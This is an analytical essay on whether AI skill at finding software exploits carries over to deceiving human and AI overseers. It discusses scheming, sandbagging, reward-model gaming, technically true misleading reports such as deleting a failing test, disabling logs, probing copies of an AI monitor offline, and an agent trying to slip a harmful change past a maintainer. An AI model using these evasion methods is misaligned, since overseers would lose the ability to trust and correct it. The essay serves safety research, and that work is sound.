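# Breaking software and deceiving overseers: how far adversarial skill transfers

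## What is being compared

In computer security, adversarial skill is the ability to make a system do what its designers tried to prevent. AI systems have recently become very good at it. AI safety researchers also worry about an AI's ability to mislead the people and AI systems that supervise its work. They disagree about whether an AI that gets better at breaking software also gets better at misleading its supervisors.

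*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using a model made by the AI company Anthropic as an agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using tools) to find flaws in software. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the agent a short prompt, essentially a request to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it had a working demonstration of a flaw or ended with nothing. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser findings.

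An agent trying to get a human reviewer to accept a harmful change to a program has to make the change work and also make it look harmless to that particular person. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an agent tried this with a real maintainer in July 2026 and failed. Such an agent must guess what the reviewer knows, which lines she will read closely and what explanation would seem ordinary to her. If she asks why the change needs network access, its answer has to fit everything it has already told her. It also cannot try a thousand answers on her to see which one works.

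The flaw-hunting agent is doing vulnerability research, the search for software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The glossary of *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a computer system or process, and an exploit as code developed to take advantage of it. More loosely, an exploit is any input or series of actions that makes a system do something its designers meant to prevent.

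Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic systems. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for both the mathematics of defeating a cipher and the search for errors in its implementation. These errors matter a great deal in practice. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a large British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not tie the PIN to the account number. Without breaking the cipher, a thief changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money.

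By contrast, an AI schemes against its supervisors when it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend while appearing to behave well. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. It explains that covertness matters because developers can detect and fix open misbehaviour, whereas a sufficiently capable schemer passes its tests and follows instructions whenever someone is monitoring it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, also reserves "scheming" for covert cases and uses "scheming-related" for behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it.

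### What an overseer can do

An overseer is a person or AI system that watches an AI's behaviour, judges it and can act on that judgement. For example, a human reviewer who finds a code change odd can ask its author why it is there and check the answer. She can remember the oddity when a similar change comes in a month later, and compare notes with a colleague who noticed something else. She can also change the rules to require two people to review every future change to that file.

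A program does none of this unless someone wrote it in beforehand. A login page may lock an account after five wrong passwords, but that limit is a set rule that an attacker can learn by trying. The page is a fixed target, meaning that its rules do not change when someone attacks it. The reviewer is an adaptive opponent, who learns from what she sees and changes her behaviour. To mislead her reliably, an agent would seem to need some theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from that.

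AI overseers fall somewhere in between. A monitoring model that reads each record of an agent's work with the same instructions and no memory of previous cases is closer to the login page than to the reviewer. It becomes more like the reviewer when its operators look at the results and rewrite the instructions.

### The three skills

Transfer is the gain in one skill that comes from learning another. Three skills from security work could transfer to deceiving overseers.

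Finding an exploit means working out where a system's real behaviour differs from what its designers expected, then finding an input that exploits the difference. Feedback is fast and clear. Some tools detect memory errors as a program runs, and Carlini and colleagues report that when they used such checks with an earlier model and sent 112 bugs to the makers of Firefox, all of them proved real. A deceiver has no comparable tool for checking whether a reviewer believes the story or is only pretending to. Testers measure exploit-finding skill in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where agents practise attacks.

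Worst-case reasoning means choosing an action based on the worst an opponent could do, not on what the opponent will probably do. According to Böhme and Moore (2013), in *A Brief Introduction to Information Security*, safety engineers can often rely on average failure rates because they guard against accidents, but security engineers face intelligent opponents who can anticipate any simple statistical rule and adapt to it. Security engineers therefore imagine an adversary with extraordinary powers, such as the ability to read every message and secretly alter any of them, and regard a design as insecure if she could defeat it. Böhme and Moore note that game theory suits strategic opponents better than probability theory does, and that engineers have traditionally used worst-case reasoning as a simpler approach. It is simpler partly because the engineer needs to know only what an opponent could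 do, not what any actual opponent believes.

The remaining skill is stealth, which means acting without being noticed or, if noticed, without arousing suspicion. *Stealth*, an entry in one of the catalogues of attack and defence methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes an attacker who blends in with legitimate activity and leaves the defensive systems intact. MITRE lists breaking security tools, so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening, as a separate tactic called "defense impairment". Stealth against logging means knowing which actions leave a record and making that record look like ordinary use.

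### Wiener's two devils

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), distinguished between a fixed target and an adaptive opponent in the early 1950s in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that scientists play a game against disorder, and that their tactics should depend on what kind of devil disorder is.

The Augustinian devil is the measure of our own weakness, not a power in itself. Finding out how it works may take everything we have, but once we have done so, it will not change its ways to confuse us again. Nature is this kind of devil, because it is hard to decode but does not bluff. The Manichaean devil is an opponent determined to win, who keeps his policy secret and changes it if we show signs of discovering it. He plays poker, and Wiener took from the mathematician John von Neumann the point that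 bluffing both wins the occasional hand and stops the other side from profiting by the certainty that a player never bluffs.

Wiener concluded from this that a research physicist's success depends on his best moments, because he has as much time as he needs and nature does not adapt to his methods, while a chess player's depends on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. The agent hunting for software flaws is in the physicist's position. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, and runs that found nothing cost only money. The agent that has to persuade a reviewer is in the chess player's position, because one clumsy message may end the attempt and put the reviewer on guard against the next one.

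Wiener went further and thought that a scientist's habits could be a handicap. He wrote that scientists are used to an honourable enemy, which tends to make them the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics. He gave no data for this observation, but it is an early version of the claim that skill against nature does not carry over to people.

Wiener's wartime work suggests that the line between the two devils is not sharp, because over a short enough time a person can be almost as predictable as a fixed target. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, describes how Wiener tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, up to 20 seconds after firing. He treated the pilot and the plane as a single mechanism. The device made remarkable predictions a couple of seconds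 ahead but never worked further ahead, and data from one pilot were little help in predicting another.

Software fits neither devil neatly. Unlike nature, it is written by people, some of whom had attackers in mind. In Anderson and Needham's terms, most engineers program "Murphy's" computer, which fails through bad luck. The designer of a cryptographic protocol (a set sequence of messages by which computers identify each other or agree on keys) has to assume a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. This opponent is a Manichaean devil, and the designer is in effect programming the "Satan's computer" of the paper's title.

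A finished protocol does not change in response to the attacker studying it. All the cunning in it was put there earlier. Anderson and Needham give the example of a protocol proposed in 1982 with a flaw that let the recipient of a message pose as its sender. Nobody noticed the flaw until 1994, and it remained unchanged for those twelve years.

The people behind software do react, though usually late. After the card fraud reached the courts and the newspapers, the British bank gave up offline withdrawals and had its machines check every transaction online. Software makers issue fixes, and attackers race to use a known flaw before users install them; the NCSC puts the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation at days. Software therefore stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly, and most of the search for flaws happens before the change. In a live network with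 analysts on duty, however, the analysts may notice an intruder and respond. Some security work is thus already practice against people, which complicates any claim that the field deals only with fixed targets.

### Capability and disposition

To scheme, an AI must be both able and inclined to do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity (or disposition), the tendency to attempt it. In its example, an AI might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the relevant commands, or it might succeed when told to but never try otherwise.

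They also break down the claim that AI systems scheme. In their account, the AI has goals that diverge from those of humans and pursues them without instruction. It knows that people would not want this and uses subterfuge to hide it. It may also know that it is an AI that people can train and prompt, and try to influence how they do so. The goals and the tendency to pursue them are matters of disposition. Subterfuge and self-knowledge require capability, and these are the parts that practice in security work might improve.

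The question of transfer is mainly about capability. A model that spends all its time finding flaws in software could become better at deception without acquiring any tendency to deceive. Dispositions may transfer too. Apollo Research sketches two toy models of how an AI might learn to game its oversight. In the first, successful gaming in one training environment makes the AI more likely to try it in others. In the second, the skill itself transfers between environments. Apollo offers these as illustrations, not predictions, and both start from gaming rather than from skill at breaking software.

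Separating the two also makes measurement easier. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses the word scheming more narrowly, for an AI that fakes good behaviour during training to gain power. Carlsmith recommends studying the components of scheming one at a time, because a full schemer would interfere with attempts to learn its motives. For example, a tester can find out whether a model understands its own situation without knowing its goals. This approach is vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, so a low score might reflect either inability or concealment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding sandbagging where humans know what action would have demonstrated the capability.

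### Why the answer matters

AI already does a lot of useful security research. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. If breaking software and deceiving overseers are separate skills, developers could give an AI difficult security work and still expect competent reviewers to see through an attempt to mislead them. If they are one skill, each gain in finding flaws also weakens oversight, and a rising score on hacking tests is also a sign that the AI is getting better at deception.

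Deception becomes more dangerous as AI takes over AI research. Apollo Research expects developers to run so many AI instances that people can no longer meaningfully supervise most of the work. A scheming AI could then steer research and training in ways its developers would not endorse, while giving a plausible justification for each choice. Catching it would depend largely on whether overseers could still recognize when a plausible justification was dishonest.

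Even if the skills are separate, an AI with only the technical one could do harm. If it can disable the logs or tamper with the monitor, it doesn't need to persuade anyone. Overseers would keep their advantage only while their tools accurately showed what the AI was doing.

A model could also get better at both breaking software and deceiving people without any transfer between the two skills. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Some of the same improvements might make a model better at deceiving people. If so, a developer would gain little by keeping security problems out of training.

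There are three main views on whether breaking software and deceiving overseers are the same skill. One is that they are different skills, and practice on code teaches little about people, because an overseer learns and code does not. Another is that they are the same skill, because an overseer is also a system with hidden assumptions, and an agent that is good at finding these in software will also find them in people and institutions. The third is that the answer depends on how the AI is built by its developers, who could give it the technical skill without the social one, for instance by keeping models of people out of it.

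## The case that they are different skills

People who think that breaking software and deceiving an overseer are separate skills can point to four differences between the tasks. A failed attempt against a program usually has no consequences, while a failed attempt against an overseer can end the whole effort. It is clear when an attack on a program has worked, but people give no clear sign that they have been deceived. Overseers also adapt between attempts, unlike programs, and they consider what the behaviour means rather than just checking whether some condition holds. An agent that has practised only on programs has learned to try many things quickly and keep whatever works, which may be close to the worst way to approach an attentive person.

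### What a failed attempt costs

Suppose that an agent has a probability p of breaking a program each time it tries. It fails on a single try with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, it fails on all of n tries with probability (1 − p)^n, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 500, this is about 99%, so an agent that fails 99 times in 100 is almost certain to get in if someone pays for enough attempts. The attempts can be cheap, as they were in the OpenBSD search, although Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could know in advance which run would find something.

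An overseer changes the sum because she may notice a failure. Let q be the probability that she catches a failed attempt, and suppose that the agent gets no further chances once she does. On each try, the agent succeeds (probability p), or it fails and she notices (probability (1 − p)q), or it fails and she does not notice (probability (1 − p)(1 − q)). An unnoticed failure puts the agent back where it started, with the same chance S of eventual success as before. So

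S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, S is about 5%. The overseer misses four failures out of five but still stops the agent about 95% of the time, because an agent that succeeds so rarely would usually fail many times first, and each failure gives her another chance to notice. On average, the agent succeeds or is caught in fewer than five tries.

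To have a 90% chance of succeeding against the overseer, the agent would need a p of about 0.64. Against a program, it could reach 90% with a p of only 0.01 by trying 230 times. Repeated tries help little against the overseer because the odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on a single try divided by q. With q = 0.2, even unlimited tries would improve the odds only by a factor of five.

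Measured rates for exploits show how fast p can change. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic gave each of two models 250 trials at turning known crashes in Firefox into working exploits, without the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice (0.8%) and Claude Mythos Preview 181 times (72.4%). With 500 tries and no penalty for failure, an agent that succeeds 0.8% of the time still has a 98% chance of getting in, almost as high as the newer model's. If an overseer caught one failure in five and stopped the agent when it did, the same agent would eventually succeed about 4% of the time, and an agent with the newer model's rate about 93% of the time. Deceiving a reviewer is a different task with its own p, which these trials did not measure. But the same arithmetic applies, so penalizing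 failure protects an overseer only from agents that fail often.

Both formulas assume that tries are independent. If a 1% average success rate comes from one easy program and 99 that the agent cannot break, 500 tries at one of the 99 achieve nothing. Some evidence suggests that extra tries do help with exploits. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan (2026) set agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. As the tasks got harder, spending more on computing kept producing solutions, and eventually the limit was the budget rather than the models.

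The formula for the overseer also assumes that q stays constant, which probably overstates the agent's chance, because an overseer who has half noticed something odd looks harder the next time. If q doubled after each unnoticed failure, from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8 and then to 1, the agent's chance would fall from about 5% to about 2.4%. But an agent that learns from its unnoticed failures would raise p.

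The effect of a failed deception also depends on who hears about it. If copies of an agent approach 50 reviewers who never compare notes, a chance of about 5% against each reviewer becomes a chance of over 90% of getting past at least one. Retries again carry no penalty, and the organisation loses the protection that each reviewer seemed to provide. Overseers can keep that protection by sharing what they catch.

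Heelan draws a similar line within security work. An agent can search for an exploit offline and use it once it has been perfected. But when it moves through someone else's network, keeps its access or copies data out, it has to do some of the searching in the real environment, where one wrong action can reveal it and end the operation. Heelan compares this to the work of engineers who keep large computer systems running, who also cannot experiment freely because one mistake might delete the main database. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated that work, and took this as a hint that AI could not yet automate the corresponding parts of hacking, though Heelan also thought it would be odd if these tasks proved impossible for AI. If the hint was right, some hacking skills did not follow automatically from skill at writing exploits, and deceiving a reviewer is even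 less like writing exploits than those skills are.

### Knowing whether it worked

An agent that writes an exploit can find out within seconds whether it works. In some of Heelan's scenarios, the exploit had to open a command line from inside an interpreter that normally cannot start other programs or use a network. A test program listened on a network port, ran the exploit and sent the command line an instruction to connect to that port. A connection showed that the exploit had worked, so no person had to check the result.

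This matters for training because developers need a way to score a model's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the solutions. In Wei's account, checking is easy when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and the checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

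Exploits do well on every count. Carlini and colleagues even measure partial success, grading the worst crash a model can cause on five levels, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next.

Deceiving an attentive reviewer is hard to train through repeated scored attempts. Her approval looks the same whether she believed the explanation, was tired or wants to see what the agent does next. A trainer who set up the scenario knows which statements were false, but has to rely on her to find out whether she believed them. If each attempt takes her ten minutes and training takes 100,000 scored attempts, she would have to work for nearly 17,000 hours. Long before the end, she would also have stopped being the unsuspecting reviewer the agent was supposed to learn to deceive.

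Easy checking also helps after training. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a piece on software engineering ("SWE") by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that an AI can write its own tests, measure its work against them and keep correcting its mistakes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Redwood estimates that the gap in performance between tasks an AI can check for itself and tasks only its trainers can check is much larger than the gap between the second kind and tasks that are harder still to check. An agent talking to a reviewer has no such test to run on her. Even if a developer paid for the 17,000 hours, the agent would therefore lack the advantage that makes AI so strong on checkable work, where it has improved fastest. Redwood also finds that AIs have rather poor judgement in unclear cases, and that this is improving more slowly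 than their general ability to work as agents.

The difficulty of scoring deception will probably delay the skill, not prevent it. Deception can be scored, but doing so takes a lot of resources. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks that are merely resource-intensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. Mythos Preview's hacking skill also emerged without explicit training, so the lack of a direct training signal for deception is weak evidence that the skill will not appear.

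Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), raises a similar doubt about political skill. A developer can build a sealed practice environment for a short coding task, but Patel sees no way to build one for the Texas politics of the 1940s, in which an AI would have to outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, expects a good deal of transfer anyway if developers train on a wide enough range of tasks. Neither has a measurement that settles the question. Greenblatt's prediction would also apply more to a model that has practised on many kinds of problem than to one that has practised mainly on exploits.

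The argument also leaves out the free ratings that users give chatbot answers, which developers can train on. Judgements from people who know the facts and are looking for deception are scarce by comparison. Training on casual approval could teach a model to please users who aren't checking its answers, but deceiving an informed overseer who is looking for deception is a different skill.

### An opponent who changes

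Software changes rarely, so knowledge about it stays useful for a long time. Heelan's agents combined known gaps in the protections around the interpreter, the same ones human exploit writers use, and found no new general way to defeat those protections. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* adds that models already contain knowledge of every documented type of bug, so finding a new flaw largely means matching known patterns and working out whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

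An agent's knowledge of a particular reviewer goes out of date when the reviewer learns something about the agent. After catching one false explanation, she may stop accepting explanations and ask for evidence. A deception may also have to last, while an exploit often has to work only once. If a false account has a 95% chance of surviving each monthly review, its chance of surviving all twelve in a year is about 54%. Overseers can also adapt before a deception fails. In what game theorists call inspection games, an inspector varies what she checks so that nobody can plan around her.

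But an overseer adapts only to what she discovers. If she never finds out that an explanation was false, she may trust the next one more. Her corrections can also backfire when developers use them in training. In the interview with Dwarkesh, Greenblatt describes a possible future in which companies penalise the deceptions they catch and unknowingly reward those they miss. Over time, this would select for deceptions that are harder to notice. When an overseer changes her checks, a deceiver's knowledge becomes less useful. But if the company also trains the AI on what she catches, it may give the AI the practice that it doesn't get from working on fixed programs.

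### Conditions and meanings

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw shows how a program can run all its checks and still accept invalid input. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver acknowledges which stretches of data have arrived. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD's code checked that the end of an acknowledged stretch was within the expected range but did not check the start. An attacker could send an acknowledgement whose start was about two billion positions from any real data. At that distance, an arithmetic overflow let the message pass two tests that no genuine acknowledgement could pass together. The code then tried to write to memory that did not exist, and the machine crashed.

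A person who understood the exchange could become suspicious without knowing about the overflow, because a computer was acknowledging data that nobody had sent. Another flaw found in the same research, in the video software FFmpeg, required a single frame divided into 65,536 slices, when real video uses a handful. Much exploit-finding consists of looking for inputs like these, which satisfy the written conditions but which no normal user would produce. An agent that took the same approach with a reviewer would arouse suspicion.

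People also reject code that passes every test. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that many AI-written changes passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, but were not good enough to merge into the project. Those changes were not attempts to deceive anyone. A harmful change would have to be good enough to merge and also hide its purpose.

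### When an agent can copy its overseer

One objection is that this case compares software with people, although many overseers will be AI systems. Software is easy to study partly because an attacker can copy it and run the copy thousands of times on their own machines, where the software's maker never sees the failed attempts. An attacker could do the same with an AI overseer, though not with a person.

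If an agent had an exact copy of its monitor, failed attempts on the copy would have no consequences, the agent would see immediately whether each attempt worked, and the copy would not change. The only remaining difference would be the monitor's ability to interpret what it reads. With 500 tries, the agent with p = 0.01 would almost certainly find something the copy accepts. If the real monitor agreed with the copy half the time, the agent's overall chance of success would be about 50%, compared with 5% against the watchful overseer. The case for separate skills is therefore much weaker when the overseer is an AI whose exact model and instructions are available to the agent. It is stronger when the operators keep these private, change them, and have people follow up on the monitor's reports.

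Ordinary training already exposes models to a simple AI overseer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those judgements, and then train the first model to get high scores from it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a reward model is easier to exploit than a person, because reward signals are usually simpler than human judgement and the model in training gets the reward model's scores directly but not the human ratings. To mislead a person as well, the model has to learn tricks that work beyond the reward model.

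An AI overseer may also share weaknesses with the agent it watches. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data or training process may make correlated errors. If they do, a second AI's approval adds less evidence than a second person's might.

### Errors that many people share

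Another objection is that human judgement has systematic errors, which can make a person easier to mislead than a program is to break. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI discuss AI that does AI safety research. Much of that research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about an AI's behaviour in the world. They recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence. Experiments eventually corrected that mistake, but a developer who wrongly judges an AI to be safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

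The argument applies even if the AI is not scheming. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. Reviewers penalise the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they tend to miss. AI systems may also make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers are not used to looking for, and the volume of AI research may push people to review it quickly.

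In the retry formula, q can vary with the type of failure. An overseer may catch 20% of failures in general but only 1% of those in her blind spot. If p = 0.01, this drop in q raises the agent's chance of eventual success from about 5% to about 50%. If other reviewers share the blind spot, comparing notes will not help them much, and in this respect they resemble a program with an unrepaired flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such blind spots but do not measure their size, and they say many current AI errors are still fairly easy to catch.

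Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect in 2024, using models that are small by today's standards. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. They then compared the judgements of each model's work from before and after RLHF.

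After RLHF, people approved of the models' work more often, though it was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than before, so the rise there was not due to less effort. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

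Later work weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that training had cut the passages to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward arguments only for how right they sounded. When they repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with full passages and a model that could read them, accuracy rose along with the reward.

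Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three original set-ups. They found that about 30% of the programming problems had been cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this and other faults explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage imitated people who have no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already led to this in real products. They dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid evaluators.

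Other research does not settle the size of the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which flawed preference data can make a model more likely to agree with users uncritically. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a different behaviour, pretending to comply with harmful requests. It compared six public models, some trained on example answers and some on preferences between answers. It found no significant difference in how often the two groups faked compliance, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

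In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers then used a crude substitute for human judgement, checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This measure agreed with the evaluators nearly as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). With ten minutes to judge a hard program, the evaluators were roughly checking conditions, as a program does, rather than assessing meaning, so an agent good at satisfying conditions would have had the right skill for misleading them.

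## The case that they are one skill

The evaluators who approved wrong programs after two or three simple tests checked something easy instead of something hard. People who think that breaking software and deceiving overseers are one skill believe that all checking works this way, whether by a login page or a code reviewer. An agent that has learned to find the difference between what a check tests and what it is for could look for that difference anywhere. They also point out that security work has long involved guessing what people think, and that someone planning a deception reasons much like someone planning a break-in.

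### What a check is for

An exploit is an input that a program accepts but should reject. In the OpenBSD flaw, the program accepted acknowledgements of data that nobody had sent. A reviewer makes the same kind of mistake when she approves a harmful code change. On this description, breaking software and deceiving a reviewer are the same search for something that a checker wrongly accepts. Experience with one should teach an agent where checkers tend to make this mistake, for example in cases that rarely arise, or where two people each assume that the other has checked.

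Security professionals call the habit of looking for such places the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail to the manufacturer for the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, then asked whether a thief could do the same. His method is to look at a rule as an attacker would and ask how to follow its letter while getting around its spirit.

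Neither example involves a computer, which supports the view that the habit applies to people and organisations too. The dealership's attendant is supposed to find out whether a customer owns the car, but he checks only that she knows a name. But a thief could exploit this without understanding the attendant, because he follows a fixed rule and would hand the car to anyone who had learned the name. If the attendant asked what had been wrong with the car, the thief would need an answer he found believable, and noticing the gap in the rule would not supply one.

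Some deceptions look much like exploits. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that every remaining test passes, the report is true, and an overseer who checks only whether each statement is true will accept it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for misleading someone with technically true statements, through framing, emphasis or what the listener will infer. The paper surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models. All 50 tested fabrication and nine tested omission, but only three touched on pragmatic distortion. Testers therefore know least about pragmatic distortion, the kind of deception to which skill at finding exploits seems most likely to transfer.

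### The two halves of the security mindset

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Yudkowsky divides Schneier's mindset into two parts. The first, ordinary paranoia, is imagining an adversary's attacks and blocking each one. The second, a deeper skill, is finding mistakes in one's own assumptions. To protect a file of passwords, an ordinary paranoid might encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. Someone with the deeper skill would store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can easily unscramble. The computer scrambles whatever a user types and compares it with the stored hash, so an attacker who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords.

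Ordinary paranoia, the part that concerns opponents, requires a programmer to see the system as someone who wants it to fail would see it. Yudkowsky compares this to being able to pass for a supporter of the other political side. His example of someone who lacks this ability is an amateur who invents a weak cipher. Asked what could go wrong, the amateur answers that the encryption is so strong that a user who loses the password will never get the data back.

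The deeper skill is about systems and the reasoning behind them. A design that rests on fewer assumptions can resist attacks its designer never imagined, so the designer has less need to predict opponents. In the dialogue, the security expert explains that the difficulty comes less from the adversary than from selection for rare failures. A program that takes a kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, random input will not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one.

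The division between ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill fits poorly with the one-skill view. Yudkowsky thinks the deeper skill is rarer, and it involves less thought about other minds. Even ordinary paranoia requires knowing little about the adversary beyond their goal of breaking the system, whereas a deceiver has to know what a particular person believes and what would change that belief.

The deeper skill seems to carry over to organisations. Yudkowsky mocks the idea of protecting a file with seven keys hidden in seven places, because whatever gets an attacker the first two will probably get the rest. Suppose seven reviewers must all approve a change, and each would wrongly approve it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all seven will approve it about once in ten million times. But if they all rely on one summary written by the agent, a summary that fools one of them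 may well fool them all, and they could all approve the change close to 10% of the time. An agent used to asking what seven keys have in common might notice that the reviewers all depend on the summary, though it would still have to write one that they believed.

Cryptographers have even described the public as a checker. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimates how much computation it would take to sabotage a standard for elliptic curves, the equations that many systems use to sign messages and agree on keys. In the paper, a central authority called Jerry picks a curve for everyone to use. Jerry must publish a curve E, a point P on it and supporting data S such that A(E, P, S) = 1, where the function A represents whether the public will accept the curve.

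The elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 came with seeds, strings of digits that anyone can hash to get part of a curve's equation. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The public could check that each curve came from its seed, and many took this as a sign that nobody had picked the curve for a hidden weakness. But an authority could try many seeds in private and publish only one. If it knew of a weakness that affected one curve in a billion, a billion tries would on average produce one weak curve that passed the check.

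Searching for that curve is a technical task. The formula assumes that Jerry can also judge people well enough to know which checks the public will accept. The public can also change its mind, as many people did about these seeds after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the NSA.

### Reading the people behind a system

Programmers create many flaws by making false assumptions, so thinking about the programmer can help a bug hunter. Someone who forgot a check in one place may have forgotten it in similar code elsewhere. Password crackers also rely on people's habits. In an example from MIRI's dialogue, a user who wanted the password "rainbow" may type "rA1nbow!" when a website requires a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark. Crackers try such substitutions early.

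In February 1940, John Herivel, a young mathematician at the British codebreaking centre Bletchley Park, made a guess about people. The German Enigma machine scrambled each letter through three rotating wheels and a plugboard. Each wheel had a movable ring with the alphabet on it, and secret daily orders told operators where to set the rings. Before sending a message, an operator was supposed to choose three letters at random and turn the wheels until those letters showed in the machine's windows. He sent the letters uncoded so that the receiver could set his own machine. British listeners could read them, but without the ring settings they could not tell the position of the wiring inside the wheels. Each ring had 26 positions, so the three rings had 17,576 possible settings.

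Herivel imagined an operator who was tired or in a hurry at the start of the day. Suppose he has just set his rings to K, D and R. Those letters were facing him as he did it, and he probably puts the wheels into the machine the same way up, so K, D and R, or letters close to them, show in the windows. He should then turn the wheels to three new letters. If he doesn't, or moves each wheel only one place, the letters he sends uncoded almost reveal the secret setting.

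The codebreakers could guess the ring setting without knowing which operators had been lazy. They could plot the letters from each station's first message of the day on a grid, where careful operators' letters would be scattered and lazy operators' letters would bunch around the ring setting. Suppose there are 40 stations, and four lazy operators send letters within a block three letters wide on each wheel. If all 40 had chosen at random, the chance that any four would bunch so closely is about 1 in 200. The block contains 27 ring settings, so searching only there cuts the number to try by a factor of about 650. The codebreakers still had to find the plugboard connections and which of 60 wheel orders was in use.

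For weeks the grid showed nothing useful. The bunching appeared in May 1940, when the German attack in the west put the operators under pressure, and the "Herivel tip" helped Bletchley Park read the German air force's main cipher again.

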